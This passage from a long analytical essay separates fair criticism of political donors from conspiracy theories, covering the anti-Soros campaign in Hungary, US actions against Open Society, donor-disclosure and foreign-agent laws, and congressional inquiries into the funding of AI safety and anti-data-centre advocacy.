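Critics also make the testable claim that these prosecutors increase crime. The criminologists Petersen, Mitchell and Yan found in 2024 that property crime in large counties rose by about 7 per cent after a progressive prosecutor took office. They found no clear rise in violent crime.

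Soros is a less dominant funder than his reputation suggests. Beaty cites research by David Wolcheck of Candid, a nonprofit that tracks grants, which ranks the Ford Foundation first among the private and community foundations that fund American democracy work. Coefficient Giving supplies more than half of the AI safety money that Weiss-Blatt counted. Soros has a smaller share of his field than Moskovitz but has attracted much grander accusations, so something other than donor concentration must explain them.

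### The campaign in Hungary

Nationalists in Hungary and Russia were already attacking Soros in the 1990s, and in 1997 Malaysia's prime minister blamed him for the fall of its currency. In the 2010s the Hungarian government spent public money spreading such accusations.

Arthur Finkelstein and George Birnbaum, two American political consultants who had worked for Benjamin Netanyahu in Israel, began advising Viktor Orbán in 2008. Orbán became prime minister in 2010 with a two-thirds majority in parliament. Birnbaum later described their work to the journalist Hannes Grassegger, whose account appeared in BuzzFeed News in 2019. Finkelstein believed that people vote against an enemy more readily than for a programme. After 2010 Hungary's opposition was too weak to serve as that enemy, so the consultants looked for another. Soros, whose scholarship had funded Orbán's own studies at Oxford, was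 rich, lived abroad and funded Hungarian groups that criticised the government. Birnbaum called him "the perfect enemy".

The refugee crisis of 2015 gave the campaign its main theme. That September Soros published an essay arguing that the European Union should accept at least a million asylum seekers a year. He proposed that the EU spend €15,000 a year on each of them for two years, to help cover housing, health care and education. A year later he lowered his figure to 300,000 people.

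In autumn 2017 the Hungarian government sent every household a questionnaire about "the Soros plan". One item said that Soros wanted member states to pay each immigrant 9 million forints in welfare. That figure, roughly €29,000, evidently came from the two payments of €15,000 he had suggested in an essay. He had meant them as EU help with the costs of receiving refugees, but the government presented them as a cash gift at Hungary's expense. Another item said he wanted migrants to get milder sentences for their crimes, which he had never proposed. A Hungarian who looked up the essay would have found the figure of a million asylum seekers there and might well have believed the rest of the questionnaire.

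That summer the government had put up posters with a picture of Soros smiling and the words "Let's not let Soros have the last laugh". News reports put the campaign's cost at about $21 million, nearly six times the $3.6 million his foundations had reportedly given in 2016 to the Hungarian organisations the government was warning about.

After the posters, parliament passed a 2017 law on foreign-funded groups, which the EU's highest court later struck down, and the "Stop Soros" laws in June 2018. Under the 2018 laws, people who organised help for asylum seekers whom the state considered ineligible could go to prison for up to a year. The Open Society Foundations had already announced in May that they would move their Budapest office to Berlin.

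Central European University, which Soros founded in 1991, also had to leave Hungary. A 2017 law required foreign-accredited universities to have a campus in their home country and an agreement between the two governments. The university arranged teaching in New York State, but Hungary would not sign the agreement. In December 2018 the university announced that it would move its American degree programmes to Vienna. EU judges ruled against the university law in 2020, after the move, and against the criminal penalties in 2021.

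Orbán won another two-thirds majority in April 2018. The campaign may have helped, but he had won the same majority in 2014, before most Hungarians had heard of any Soros plan.

### Paid protesters and migrant caravans

The American broadcaster Glenn Beck called Soros "the puppet master" on Fox News in 2010. By 2018 the president was making similar claims.

That September, two women stopped Senator Jeff Flake in a lift at the Capitol to object to Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the Supreme Court. A week later, Donald Trump wrote that the "elevator screamers" were paid professionals, and that Soros and others had paid for the protesters' signs. His claim had some basis, because one of the women, Ana Maria Archila, helped run an advocacy group that had received Soros money. But it denied that she could be sincere, even though she had told Flake that she was a survivor of sexual assault, which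 was reason enough to protest.

Some groups do pay protesters. Crozier (2026), in *Soros-funded group offers to pay student protesters*, reports that Dissenters, which has received money from Soros's network, runs a programme that pays students to protest against "the Military Industrial Complex". This is fair to report and readers can check it, but it is evidence about only one programme. To show that Soros pays for student protest in general, a critic would need to find out how many protesters took money and whether it came from Soros's grants.

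In October 2018 several thousand people, mostly from Honduras, set out on foot towards the United States. Congressman Matt Gaetz posted a video of people receiving cash and asked whether Soros was behind it. Journalists found that the video came from Guatemala, and Open Society denied paying anyone. When a reporter asked Trump on 31 October whether Soros was funding the caravan, he said he "wouldn't be surprised". Nobody has produced evidence of a payment. People who promoted the theory also ignored the poverty and gang violence that Hondurans had been fleeing for years.

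### An old story and the violence of October 2018

The theory resembles an older one about Jews. *The Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, a forgery first published in Russia in 1903, was presented as a record of Jewish leaders planning to control the world through banks and newspapers. Later versions kept the same villain, a rich Jew who works in secret, is loyal to no country, and uses money to control other people. In March 2018 Orbán told a crowd that Hungary was fighting an enemy who was "not national but international", who speculated with money and had no homeland of his own. He did not say that this enemy was Jewish, but listeners could tell from the description.

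Birnbaum, who is Jewish, said he had not thought about Soros's religion when planning the campaign. That may be true, but people scrawled "stinking Jew" on some of the posters, so some of the public saw them as an attack on a Jew, whatever the consultants intended.

On 22 October 2018 a pipe bomb was found in the mailbox of Soros's home in New York State. Cesar Sayoc, a Trump supporter who had attacked Soros online, had sent it and 15 others, which went to prominent Democrats, other critics of Trump and the broadcaster CNN. None exploded, and a judge later sentenced Sayoc to 20 years in prison. On 27 October Robert Bowers murdered 11 worshippers at the Tree of Life synagogue in Pittsburgh. He had just written that HIAS, a Jewish charity that helps refugees, "likes to bring invaders in that kill our people".

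Bowers attacked a synagogue because he believed that Jews were bringing in migrants to harm the country, and that month politicians and broadcasters were telling millions of people much the same thing about Soros, who is Jewish. But Bowers blamed HIAS rather than Soros, and he despised Trump, so it would be too simple to say that the claims about Soros caused these attacks.

### The US government and Open Society

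In 2025 prosecutors took up the accusation. In August, Trump accused Soros and his foundations of funding violent protests. After a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk on 10 September, the administration stepped up its threats against left-wing groups.

On 22 September Aakash Singh, a senior Justice Department official, told federal prosecutors in at least seven states to prepare investigations of the Open Society Foundations. He suggested possible charges including racketeering, arson, wire fraud and material support for terrorism, according to *DOJ official directs prosecutors to prepare probes of George Soros' foundation* (Faulders, Mallin and Thomas, 2025). Singh started with an organisation and a list of possible crimes, whereas prosecutors normally start with a suspected crime.

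On 25 September, Trump signed NSPM-7, a memorandum on political violence. According to the Council on Foundations' *Presidential Memorandum*, the White House believes that recent political violence "does not emerge organically" and is part of an organised campaign. This is the astroturfing accusation applied to violence and backed by law enforcement powers. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Trump told the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) to make sure that no tax-exempt group was directly or indirectly financing such violence. He also called Soros "a likely candidate" for prosecution, though Michigan Public (2025) noted that it wasn't clear what the charge would be.

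The administration's supporters did offer some specifics. The Capital Research Center, a conservative research group, claimed in *Open Society, Closed Eyes* (2025) that Open Society had given more than $80 million since 2016 to groups "tied to terrorism or extremist violence". These included the Ruckus Society, which it says trained activists in sabotage, and the Sunrise Movement, a climate group that endorsed a campaign in which some activists face terrorism charges. If Open Society knowingly paid for sabotage, prosecutors should act. But the $80 million is the total that went to these groups, and most of it could have paid for lawful work. Endorsing a campaign is also very different from committing the crimes some of its activists are charged with, and Open Society, as a funder, is even further removed from those crimes.

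In its *Statement on Politically Motivated Attacks on Open Society*, Open Society Foundations said that it condemns terrorism, does not fund it, and expects grantees to obey the law. Its budget suggests that it has not retreated. Of the $300 million it pledged in May 2026, it had already committed $20 million for that year to work that includes lawsuits and the defence of nonprofits. *Targeted by Trump, Soros’ foundation answers with a $30 million bet* (Pollard, 2026) reports a separate pledge for groups fighting antisemitism and anti-Muslim hatred.

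In August 2026 the New York Post reported that close associates of Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent were drawing up a "blueprint" for revoking the tax exemptions of Open Society and other left-leaning groups, and hoped to finish much of the work before the midterm elections. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, noted that the plan also included civil penalties and "massive back payments".

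Senators Ron Wyden and Raphael Warnock demanded the blueprint in a letter to Bessent and the head of the IRS (Senate Finance Committee, 2026). They pointed out that senior officials who ask the IRS to audit a particular taxpayer can go to prison for up to five years. Earlier in the year, the head of the IRS had testified that the president's statements about his opponents had "no influence" on the agency.

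The senators also reminded Bessent that he had been chief investment officer at Soros Fund Management. A map of the Soros network based on personal connections would therefore have to include Bessent, whose department reportedly wants to punish the network.

In May, the Justice Department would not tell Beaty whether it was investigating Open Society. By early December 2026, more than 14 months after Singh's directive, there was no public sign of a charge against the foundations or of a decision to revoke their exemption.

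### Telling the two apart

Four questions separate criticism of a donor from a conspiracy theory about one:

- Does the statement name particular grants or actions, or does it give the donor control over almost everything?
- What evidence would make the speaker withdraw it?
- Does it allow that grantees and supporters may have their own motives?
- Is it about what the donor did, or about the donor's ethnicity or religion?

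"Soros spent millions on elections for prosecutors" passes all four. "Soros sent the caravan" fails the third, and it also failed the second, since many people went on believing it after the video turned out to come from another country. A statement can pass and still be false, because the test is meant to ensure that other people can check it and argue about it.

Most of the main charges against AI safety donors pass, though some only in part. The last two rows of the table are invented.

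| Statement | Specific? | Could evidence refute it? | Room for other motives? | About conduct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving supplies most of the field's money (Weiss-Blatt) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The Anthropic shares create a conflict of interest | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The donors run a "$43 billion machine" (Bull Moose Project) | Yes | Yes | Hardly | Yes |
| $1 billion of "propaganda money" turned Americans against AI (Sacks) | Partly | Yes, with good polling | No | Yes |
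| Everyone who warns about extinction is working for effective altruists, including those who deny it | No | No | No | Barely |
| Moskovitz pays for AI safety because he is Jewish | No | No | No | No |

Sacks named a sum and a result, so researchers can test his claim. He fails the third question because he left out the possibility that people worry about AI for their own reasons. Politico, Weiss-Blatt and Sacks did not base their charges on anyone's ethnicity, which is an important difference from the Hungarian campaign.

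*Soros Groups Orchestrated China-Funded Scheme To Harass Seattle Data Center Developers* (Catenacci, 2026) reports that a union electrician sued a Soros foundation in November 2026, alleging that it conspired in a Chinese-backed scheme to obstruct construction of AI data centres in Seattle. The allegations are unproven, but they concern a named defendant and a court can test them. Such a conspiracy is a poor explanation for the whole movement against data centres, however. In the week the suit was filed, American voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures restricting data centres. A foundation can pay organisers to campaign for a measure, but people vote in private, and many were presumably concerned about their electricity bills.

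### "Conspiracy theory" as a shield

Critics of rich donors reply that the label "conspiracy theory" can protect the powerful. Philip Morris secretly set up a national coalition for sound science, but anyone who said so in 1994 would have sounded paranoid. A rule against believing in hidden sponsors would have protected the company, but the four questions would not have, because the claim named a sponsor and an act, and internal documents could have disproved it.

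Soros's defenders have sometimes been too quick to call criticism of him antisemitic. When Alvin Bragg, Manhattan's district attorney, charged Trump with crimes in 2023, Republicans called Bragg "Soros-funded", and some of Bragg's defenders called the phrase antisemitic. Soros had given $1 million to the political committee of Color of Change, a civil rights group, soon after it endorsed Bragg in 2021, and the committee spent about half that much supporting him. Soros said that he had not contributed to Bragg's campaign and did not know him. "Soros-funded" was misleading, but it referred to a real donation, and people who explained the donation gave a better answer than those who called the phrase antisemitic. It would have been fairer to object to the suggestion that Soros had ordered the prosecution, because there was no evidence that he had.

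Even Jewish and Israeli officials disagreed about when criticism of Soros in Hungary became conspiracy theory. In July 2017, Israel's ambassador called for an end to the government's posters of Soros after Hungarian Jewish leaders complained. Israel's foreign ministry then added that it had not meant to rule out criticism of Soros, who funded groups critical of Israel's government. Both positions are reasonable, since a government can object to a donor's grants without putting his face on posters across the country.

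In *Trump's Attack on Philanthropy*, Neier and LaMarche (2026) defend Open Society, where both used to hold senior posts, but acknowledge a long-standing tension over the role of wealthy donors in public life. AI safety donors are in a similar position. Moskovitz can fairly call it a conspiracy theory to claim that he controls everyone who fears AI, but if somebody asks which nonprofit holds his Anthropic shares, he can only answer or refuse to.

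## Disclosure rules, foreign-agent laws and official inquiries

Moskovitz can decline to name the nonprofit that holds his Anthropic shares because no American law requires him to answer reporters' questions. A legislature could limit that freedom by requiring advocacy groups to publish their donors' names. Supporters of such rules think people judge a campaign better when they know who paid for it. Opponents reply that a hostile government or an angry neighbour can also use a donor list to find people to punish.

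In United States v. Harriss (1954), the US Supreme Court upheld a law requiring lobbyists to report who paid them. The court feared that without such a law, special interests could drown out the public while "masquerading as proponents of the public weal". That describes astroturfing well, though the court wrote it three decades before Bentsen's joke about his mail.

### The NAACP's members and the Kochs' donors

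The U.S. Supreme Court decided the leading case for privacy, *NAACP v. Alabama*, four years later. In 1956 Alabama's attorney general sued to expel the NAACP from the state on the ground that it had never registered as an out-of-state corporation. He demanded its records, including the names of its Alabama members. The NAACP handed over nearly everything except the names, and a judge fined it $100,000.

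In 1958 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Alabama could not force the NAACP to hand over its membership list. Members whose names had become public had lost their jobs and faced threats and violence, and the Court found that giving the state a list would deter people from joining. It held that Alabama's reasons for wanting the list did not justify that harm. The legal fight continued for years, and the NAACP returned to the state only in 1964, according to the Encyclopedia of Alabama's *NAACP v. Alabama*.

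This protection has not covered every unpopular group. In 1961 the court voted 5–4 to uphold a law that made Communist organisations give the government their membership lists, according to Middle Tennessee State University's entry on the NAACP case. The NAACP had been willing to name its officers and was protecting its ordinary members. Nobody had asked the court whether a foundation that paid for most of a group's work could stay secret too.

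Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta (2021) came much closer to that question. California required charities to give the state attorney general a copy of Schedule B, the part of their federal tax return that names large donors. The usual threshold is $5,000 a year, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021). Many charities with broad public support have a higher threshold and list only donors who give more than 2 per cent of contributions, which is $200,000 for a charity that raises $10 million. The charitable arm of the Koch group Americans for Prosperity refused to hand over the names, as did the Thomas More Law Center, a conservative Christian group.

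The court struck down the rule by six votes to three. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that a state must fit a disclosure rule closely to its purpose, though the rule need not be the least intrusive one possible. California said it needed the names to catch fraud, but it collected them from tens of thousands of charities and had hardly ever used them to start an investigation. It had also promised to keep the forms confidential, but left nearly 2,000 of them on a website where the public could find them.

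Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued for the three dissenters that the challengers should have had to show that disclosure was likely to hurt their donors. Many donors are happy to be named, and some put their names on buildings. UC Law San Francisco's *The Supreme Court Strikes Down California's Charitable Donors Disclosure Law* explains that she thought it wrong to automatically apply the same scrutiny to a confidential tax form in modern California as to the disclosure of NAACP members, who had risked violence in the Jim Crow South. SCOTUSblog's *Divided court invalidates California donor-disclosure rules* (2021) reports that she warned the ruling could extend beyond charities to campaign contributions.

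Sotomayor has the better argument about very large donors, who are usually much harder to intimidate than a teacher in Montgomery. But the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the American Civil Liberties Union supported the Koch group in this case because they expected hostile officials to misuse such lists again. The Trump administration's pressure on Soros's foundations shows they had reason to worry about rich donors too.

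### What American nonprofits have to reveal

*Bonta* concerned what a state may collect. It did not change what charities must file with the IRS, as Steptoe's *Supreme Court Strikes Down California Donor Disclosure Rules for Charities* points out. The federal rules depend on the kind of organisation:

| | Must the public be able to see its donors? | Must the public be able to see its grants? |
|---|---|---|
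| Private foundation, such as Good Ventures | Yes | Yes |
| Public charity, such as a 501(c)(3) think tank | No, though the IRS gets the large donors' names | Yes, for larger grants to American organisations |
| Charity running donor-advised funds | No, and it need not say which donor was behind which grant | Yes, as for other charities |
| 501(c)(4) | No, and since 2020 it need not name donors to the IRS either | Yes, as for charities |
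| Super PAC | Yes, above $200 a year | Yes, with its other spending |

A reader can therefore trace money from Good Ventures to a think tank through the foundation's tax return, even if the think tank doesn't disclose it. This is usually not possible if the money goes through a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity such as the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, where the donor recommends grants and the charity makes them. If the nonprofit that took Moskovitz's Anthropic shares is a private foundation, its public tax return for 2025 will have to list the gift. If it is another kind of nonprofit, the public may never see him named as the donor.

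These rules make the most open donors the easiest to accuse. Weiss-Blatt could add up Coefficient Giving's funding because Coefficient publishes its grants. Nobody can do the same for 501(c)(4)s such as Build American AI or Innovation Council Action. A donor would reasonably conclude that secrecy is safer. A disclosure rule covering both sides would also help accusers, but it would help them equally, and groups would no longer be at a disadvantage for being more open than the law requires.

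### How foreign-agent laws work

Foreign-agent laws require groups with foreign funding or direction to register, report or carry a label. The most important detail is what triggers the requirement, which can be following a foreigner's instructions or simply taking a foreigner's money.

| Law | Trigger | Label | Reporting | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), 1938 | Political or publicity work at the order, request or direction of a foreign principal | A notice on materials naming the principal | Contracts, payments and activities, updated every six months | Up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine |
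| Russia, 2012 | Any foreign money plus "political activity" | "Foreign agent" on publications | Activities twice a year, spending every quarter, a yearly audit | Fines, closure, prison |
| Hungary, 2017 | 7.2 million forints a year from abroad, about €23,000 | "Organisation supported from abroad" | Foreign support, with larger donors named | Fines, then dissolution |
| Georgia, 2024 | More than 20 per cent of income from abroad | Registered as "pursuing the interests of a foreign power" | A yearly financial declaration | 25,000 lari, about $9,000, with more for each month of refusal |
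| Georgia, 2025 | Much the same as FARA | As FARA | As FARA | Up to five years in prison |

Congress passed FARA to expose Nazi propaganda. Its broad definition of a foreign principal includes foreign governments, companies, charities and individuals, and even American citizens who live abroad. Prosecutors have to show that a group acted as the principal's agent, and a grant alone is not enough to show this. The law also has exemptions, including one for some people who register as ordinary lobbyists for a private foreign client.

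In 1951 the government prosecuted W. E. B. Du Bois, a founder of the NAACP, under FARA. He chaired a peace group that had circulated an international petition against nuclear weapons. The judge acquitted him because prosecutors had not shown that his group was acting for the foreign committee they named, which required more than agreeing with foreigners and spreading their petition.

Laws that count foreign money would also give odd results for AI safety groups. Jaan Tallinn is Estonian, so an American group that got a quarter of its budget from him would have to register under a rule like Georgia's in 2024. Georgetown's CSET got almost all its early funding from one couple, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, but it would not have to register because they are American. Such a law measures how much of a group's money is foreign, so it doesn't show how much the group depends on a single donor.

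### What happened to the groups

Russia's foreign-agent law at first covered organisations and was presented as no harsher than FARA. Few groups agreed to register as foreign agents, a term many Russians take to mean "spies", so in 2014 parliament let the Justice Ministry register them without their consent. One of the first groups punished was Golos, which monitors elections. The foreign money in its case was a human rights prize that Golos said it had returned. Human Rights Watch counted 158 groups designated by mid-2018, and about 30 that had closed rather than carry the label.

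Russia's parliament later extended the foreign-agent law to media and individuals. In December 2021 the Supreme Court ordered the closure of Memorial, which documented Soviet crimes, for failing to label its material. A new law in 2022 dropped the requirement of foreign money, so "foreign influence" was enough. The European Court of Human Rights ruled that year that Russia had violated the rights of 73 organisations, but Russia had left the court's system and ignored the judgment. The register passed 1,000 names in 2025, and that October Russia made it easier to bring criminal charges against people who break the rules.

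Hungary's law was milder and lasted only four years. Several well-known groups refused to register, and the authorities did not dissolve them. In June 2020 the European Union's Court of Justice ruled that the law restricted the free movement of capital and violated the rights to privacy, data protection and association. The court accepted that a government may want to make the funding of influential groups more transparent. But Hungary had applied its rule to any group whose foreign funding passed a low threshold, regardless of the group's influence, and had treated foreign money as suspicious in itself. Parliament repealed the law in 2021, but two years later Hungary created a Sovereignty Protection Office that could investigate foreign-funded groups.

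In Georgia, most groups boycotted the 2024 foreign-agent law, which had drawn huge protests in Tbilisi. Fewer than 500 organisations, out of many thousands, applied to register by that September's deadline. The government then adopted a near copy of FARA, in force since 31 May 2025, and a rule that foreign donors need its approval before making a grant. In August 2025 prosecutors froze the bank accounts of seven leading groups. The freezes were part of an investigation into alleged "sabotage", so they can't be counted as results of either foreign-agent law, but the government had been accusing the same groups of foreign loyalties.

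Georgia's leaders defend the 2025 act by pointing out that it is based on an American law. The wording is very similar, but a law that depends on what counts as a "request" gives great power to whoever decides that. American groups can expect an independent judge to ask for evidence, as the judge in Du Bois's case did, while Georgian groups have much less reason to expect this.

The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) remains in force, though prosecutors use it less broadly than its text allows. In February 2025 the attorney general, Pam Bondi, told them to limit criminal charges to conduct "similar to more traditional espionage by foreign government actors". This should protect ordinary nonprofits, but a new attorney general could quickly withdraw the instruction.

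### Alberta's inquiry into foreign-funded environmentalists

An official inquiry can test an accusation without a new law. In July 2019 Jason Kenney, the premier of Alberta, appointed the forensic accountant Steve Allan to investigate claims that American foundations were funding a campaign to keep the province's oil in the ground. The claims had some basis, since American foundations had paid Canadian groups to oppose the oil sands and their pipelines, and a strategy paper for one such campaign had been public for years.

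Allan's budget rose from C$2.5 million to C$3.5 million, and he got several extensions. The government published his report in October 2021. His accountants found C$1.28 billion of foreign funding for Canadian environmental work between 2003 and 2019, but they could tie only about C$54 million of it (4 per cent), or roughly C$3 million a year, to campaigns against Alberta's oil and gas. Kenney's government had set up a publicity office to defend the oil industry, whose first annual budget was C$30 million.

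"No individual or organization, in my view, has done anything illegal," Allan wrote. He thought the campaigns might have contributed to the cancellation of some projects, but could not say that they alone had caused it. He also recommended that nonprofits disclose more about their funding.

The inquiry confirmed that the money existed and rejected the suggestion of wrongdoing. Its C$3.5 million cost might have been worthwhile if it had ended the argument, but politicians who supported the accusation could still cite the C$1.28 billion, and the environmental groups could cite its finding about the law. Allan held no public hearings, which made it harder for outsiders to check how he had sorted the grants. The groups had also spent more than two years under official suspicion.

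### Exxon and the Rockefellers

In 2015 InsideClimate News and a team at Columbia University's journalism school reported that Exxon's scientists had understood the danger of climate change decades earlier, and that the company later spread doubt about it. Charities run by the Rockefeller family, whose fortune came from Exxon's predecessor Standard Oil, had helped fund both projects. New York's attorney general subpoenaed Exxon that November, and Massachusetts followed.

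Exxon and its allies said that the Rockefeller family had organised a conspiracy. They had evidence of coordination from a January 2016 meeting of activists at the Rockefeller Family Fund's offices in Manhattan. The agenda included establishing "in public's mind that Exxon is a corrupt institution". Later that year, the fund's leaders wrote that they had paid for the reporting on Exxon and were proud of it.

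In July 2016 Lamar Smith, the Republican chairman of the House science committee, subpoenaed the two attorneys general and eight organisations, including the Rockefeller Family Fund and the Rockefeller Brothers Fund. He wanted their communications with one another about investigating Exxon. They refused, saying he was trying to punish them for political speech, and the committee never voted to hold them in contempt.

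Exxon also sued the attorneys general to stop their investigations. Judge Valerie Caproni dismissed the case in March 2018, saying Exxon relied on "extremely thin allegations and speculative inferences". The activists may have wanted to damage Exxon, but that did not show that state officials lacked an honest reason to suspect fraud.

New York then took Exxon to trial on claims that it had misled investors about the costs of future climate rules, and lost in December 2019 because it had not proved them. The Rockefellers' funding did not decide either ruling. The documents the reporters found were real regardless of who paid for the search, and the state had the same burden of proof.

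### Official inquiries into AI advocacy

Official inquiries came closest to the main AI safety donors in July 2024, when Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate's commerce committee, sent questions to the Commerce Department, the National Science Foundation and other bodies about outsiders paying the salaries of federal AI staff, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2024). The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin* names Moskovitz and Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, who had used the same law to place associates in the White House. The inquiry was sensible because it went to the agencies that had accepted the staff and asked about two donors with different interests.

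Cruz then made a weaker case in November 2024, when he asked the Justice Department to investigate whether foreign organisations were breaking FARA by trying to influence American AI policy. His main example was the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British nonprofit. Mondaq's *Senator Urges DOJ to Investigate Foreign Influence Over US AI Policy* lists the activities he objected to, including co-hosting a conference, sending comments to federal agencies, lobbying policymakers and testifying at a Senate forum on AI. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024), Europeans were trying to "hamstring" American AI.

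FARA can apply to someone who lobbies in the United States for a foreign charity, so the legal question was real. But the Centre had made its comments under its own name, and one of its main funders, Open Philanthropy, was an American organisation based in California. There is no public sign that the department acted on the letter.

In 2025 Cruz, by then chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, investigated the Future of Privacy Forum, which had received federal grants and worked with state legislators on AI bills. The committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds* complains that the forum had retitled an old press release to remove its praise for Biden's executive order on AI. Congress has a strong claim to know how public money was spent, and the change to the press release is worth asking about. But the forum works mainly on privacy and data,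 and the inquiry was about federal grants, so it provides no evidence about donors who fear human extinction from AI.

By 2026 the attention of Congress had moved to opposition to data centres. In May the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a think tank that favours building more American computing capacity, published *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026). It blames Chinese and Russian state media, foreign billionaires, and a network of left-wing nonprofits funded by Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman who lives in Shanghai. Within ten weeks the report had prompted or supplied evidence for at least three letters from members of Congress:

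- On 4 June Republicans who lead the House energy committee asked for a briefing from the FBI and the president's science council. Gizmodo's *Republicans Claim Anti-Data Center Movement Is a Chinese Psy-Op* notes that David Sacks, who had already accused AI safety donors of manufacturing public fear, co-chaired the council.
- On 10 June Senator Tom Cotton asked the Justice Department for a full investigation.
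- On 21 July six House members, led by Lance Gooden, asked the department whether groups that lobby on data centres or chip exports should register under FARA.

Portuondo (2026) observes in *Republicans probe China's influence in data center opposition* that the reports behind the June letter show funding relationships and similar messages but do not establish direct coordination between foreign governments and particular campaigns. Food & Water Watch, which has led the push for a moratorium, answered that people were angry about their energy bills and water. When a reporter asked Trump whether he worried that China was funding the movement, he said, "No, I'm not worried about it."

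The Bitcoin Policy Institute says that foreign-linked charities have put more than $2 billion into American advocacy. Like Alberta's C$1.28 billion, that total is too broad to measure the campaign at issue, because it covers advocacy on every subject. The institute says that 12 groups that actively oppose data centres received $39 million, or about 2 per cent of the total. That is all the money the groups got from foreign donors, not the amount they spent on data centres. Office of Sen. Cotton (2026) repeats the $2 billion figure and says that a "significant portion" reached groups driving the campaign against data centres.

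Cotton's letter also says that various investigations have found the Chinese government to be the "ultimate paymaster" of Singham's network. The institute takes that phrase from a police charge sheet in Delhi, in a case about an Indian news site. No court had yet tested the accusations in the charge sheet.

The evidence about Singham is more serious than the evidence about the movement as a whole. He reportedly gave about $278 million to six American nonprofits between 2017 and 2023, and the New York Times found that groups in his network shared staff and interviewed one another without disclosing their ties. Because he lives abroad, he can count as a foreign principal. FARA could apply to the groups if prosecutors found that they acted at his request, regardless of Beijing's role. Cotton acknowledged in June that no entity in the network had been charged under the act. The letter from the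 Office of Rep. Gooden (2026) cites a Fox News report that the Justice Department began a grand jury investigation of Singham's funding later that month.

On the day of Gooden's letter, the House tax committee subpoenaed the People's Forum, a New York group that Singham funds. The committee sought the group's contracts with foreign entities, its communications with Singham, and information about its donors and the groups it supports, according to *The People's Forum, NYC-based activist group, hit with House subpoena* (Sundaram, 2026). The committee's chairman said the records would help expose Chinese influence operations. The group's director called the subpoena a political attack on opponents of the administration.

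The People's Forum can't simply rely on the NAACP's victory. In 1975 the Supreme Court refused to block a Senate subpoena for the bank records of a group that ran coffee houses for soldiers opposed to the Vietnam War, though the group said exposure would scare off donors. The Constitution protects Congress's proceedings from most lawsuits, so a group that objects usually has to refuse to comply and wait to see whether Congress enforces the demand, as the Rockefeller funds did.

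Orrick's *State Attorneys General Update* (2026) reports that a group of Republican state attorneys general asked the Justice Department in early 2026 to investigate more than 150 American organisations with foreign funding.

None of these 2025 and 2026 inquiries targeted Coefficient Giving, Good Ventures or Moskovitz. The International Center for Not-for-Profit Law's *Congressional Investigations Tracker*, which lists selected investigations, has about two dozen entries from mid-March to mid-May 2026. They concern Planned Parenthood, the Democratic donation platform ActBlue, universities and many others, but no AI safety funder. About a third are tagged "foreign influence". Both parties take concentrated American money, and Congress seems to find foreign money a more useful subject.

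### Neutral rules and targeted ones

A rule is more likely to be fair if its authors would accept it for groups they like. Some features make that easier to check:

- It depends on conduct, such as how much a group spends on lobbying or whether it takes instructions, and not on where a donor was born.
- It has a threshold high enough to leave ordinary members alone.
- It covers companies and their allies as well as charities.
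- It follows money back through intermediaries to the person who first gave it.
- Its label states a fact, such as "funded mainly by Good Ventures", instead of calling the group an agent.
- A court decides disputes, the penalty for late paperwork is a fine and not closure, and donors can stay private if they can show they are in danger.

In 2022, Arizona voters approved, by about 72 per cent, a law that makes groups spending more than $50,000 on a statewide campaign name the original source of contributions above $5,000. The law applies in the same way to unions, oil companies and AI billionaires. Donors who object can keep their money out of campaign advertising, and people who face a serious risk of harm are exempt. Opponents have challenged the law in court, relying partly on *Bonta*.

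Inquiries need a different safeguard because they always target someone. An investigator should be able to name the suspected offence before demanding records, and the records demanded should be relevant to that suspicion. OpenAI's request for Encode's messages about a safety bill was not relevant in this way.

A rule could require every group that spends more than $50,000 a year on influencing policy to name any donor who supplies more than 10 per cent of its budget. In the imaginary port city, Neighbours for a Working Harbour would have to name the cruise line. The Dockside Residents' League would have to name its foundation, which it already does, but none of its 4,000 members, because each supplies only about 0.01 per cent of its budget. In 1994 the same rule would have made TASSC name only Philip Morris, so its 14 other funders could not have hidden the company's role.

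## Experiments on whether the accusation changes minds

Supporters of disclosure laws and critics of AI safety groups both assume that people judge a campaign differently once they know who paid for it. Researchers can test this with a survey experiment, in which they randomly assign people to read different versions of a story and then ask everyone the same questions. Because the assignment is random, a large gap between the groups' answers is good evidence that the difference between the versions caused it.

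There seems to be no published experiment on the funding of AI advocacy. The nearest ones concern companies' front groups, foreign help for protesters, a bill written by the Gates Foundation, and attack ads from unfamiliar groups. These experiments measure only what people told researchers, unlike the study of rain at Tea Party rallies, which used real votes.

### Front groups before and after exposure

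Front groups can change the minds of people who don't recognise them as such. In an experiment published in 2011, participants used either grassroots websites or astroturf websites that played down human responsibility for global warming. Those who used the astroturf sites became less certain about the causes of global warming and humans' role in it.

That comparison can't show how much the disguise helped, because the two kinds of site also argued for opposite positions. The same arguments might have worked just as well on an oil company's own website.

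Pfau, Haigh and colleagues (2007), in *The Influence of Corporate Front-Group Stealth Campaigns*, also tested what happens when a front group's corporate backing is exposed. According to PR Watch's *Tracking the Front Group "Boomerang"*, they recruited 204 students from introductory communication classes and used three policy issues: wetlands, the price of prescription drugs under Medicare, and litter. The students mildly favoured government action on at least one of these issues but knew little about it.

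The front groups' messages weakened the students' support for the policy and improved their opinion of the groups, but not of the company behind them. When the students later learned about the company's role, the groups' gains disappeared and the students' opinion of the company got worse. A company whose front group is exposed may end up worse off than if it had done nothing. This fits Edward Walker's view that deceptive campaigns often backfire. However, students who knew little about the issues may have been unusually easy to sway in both directions.

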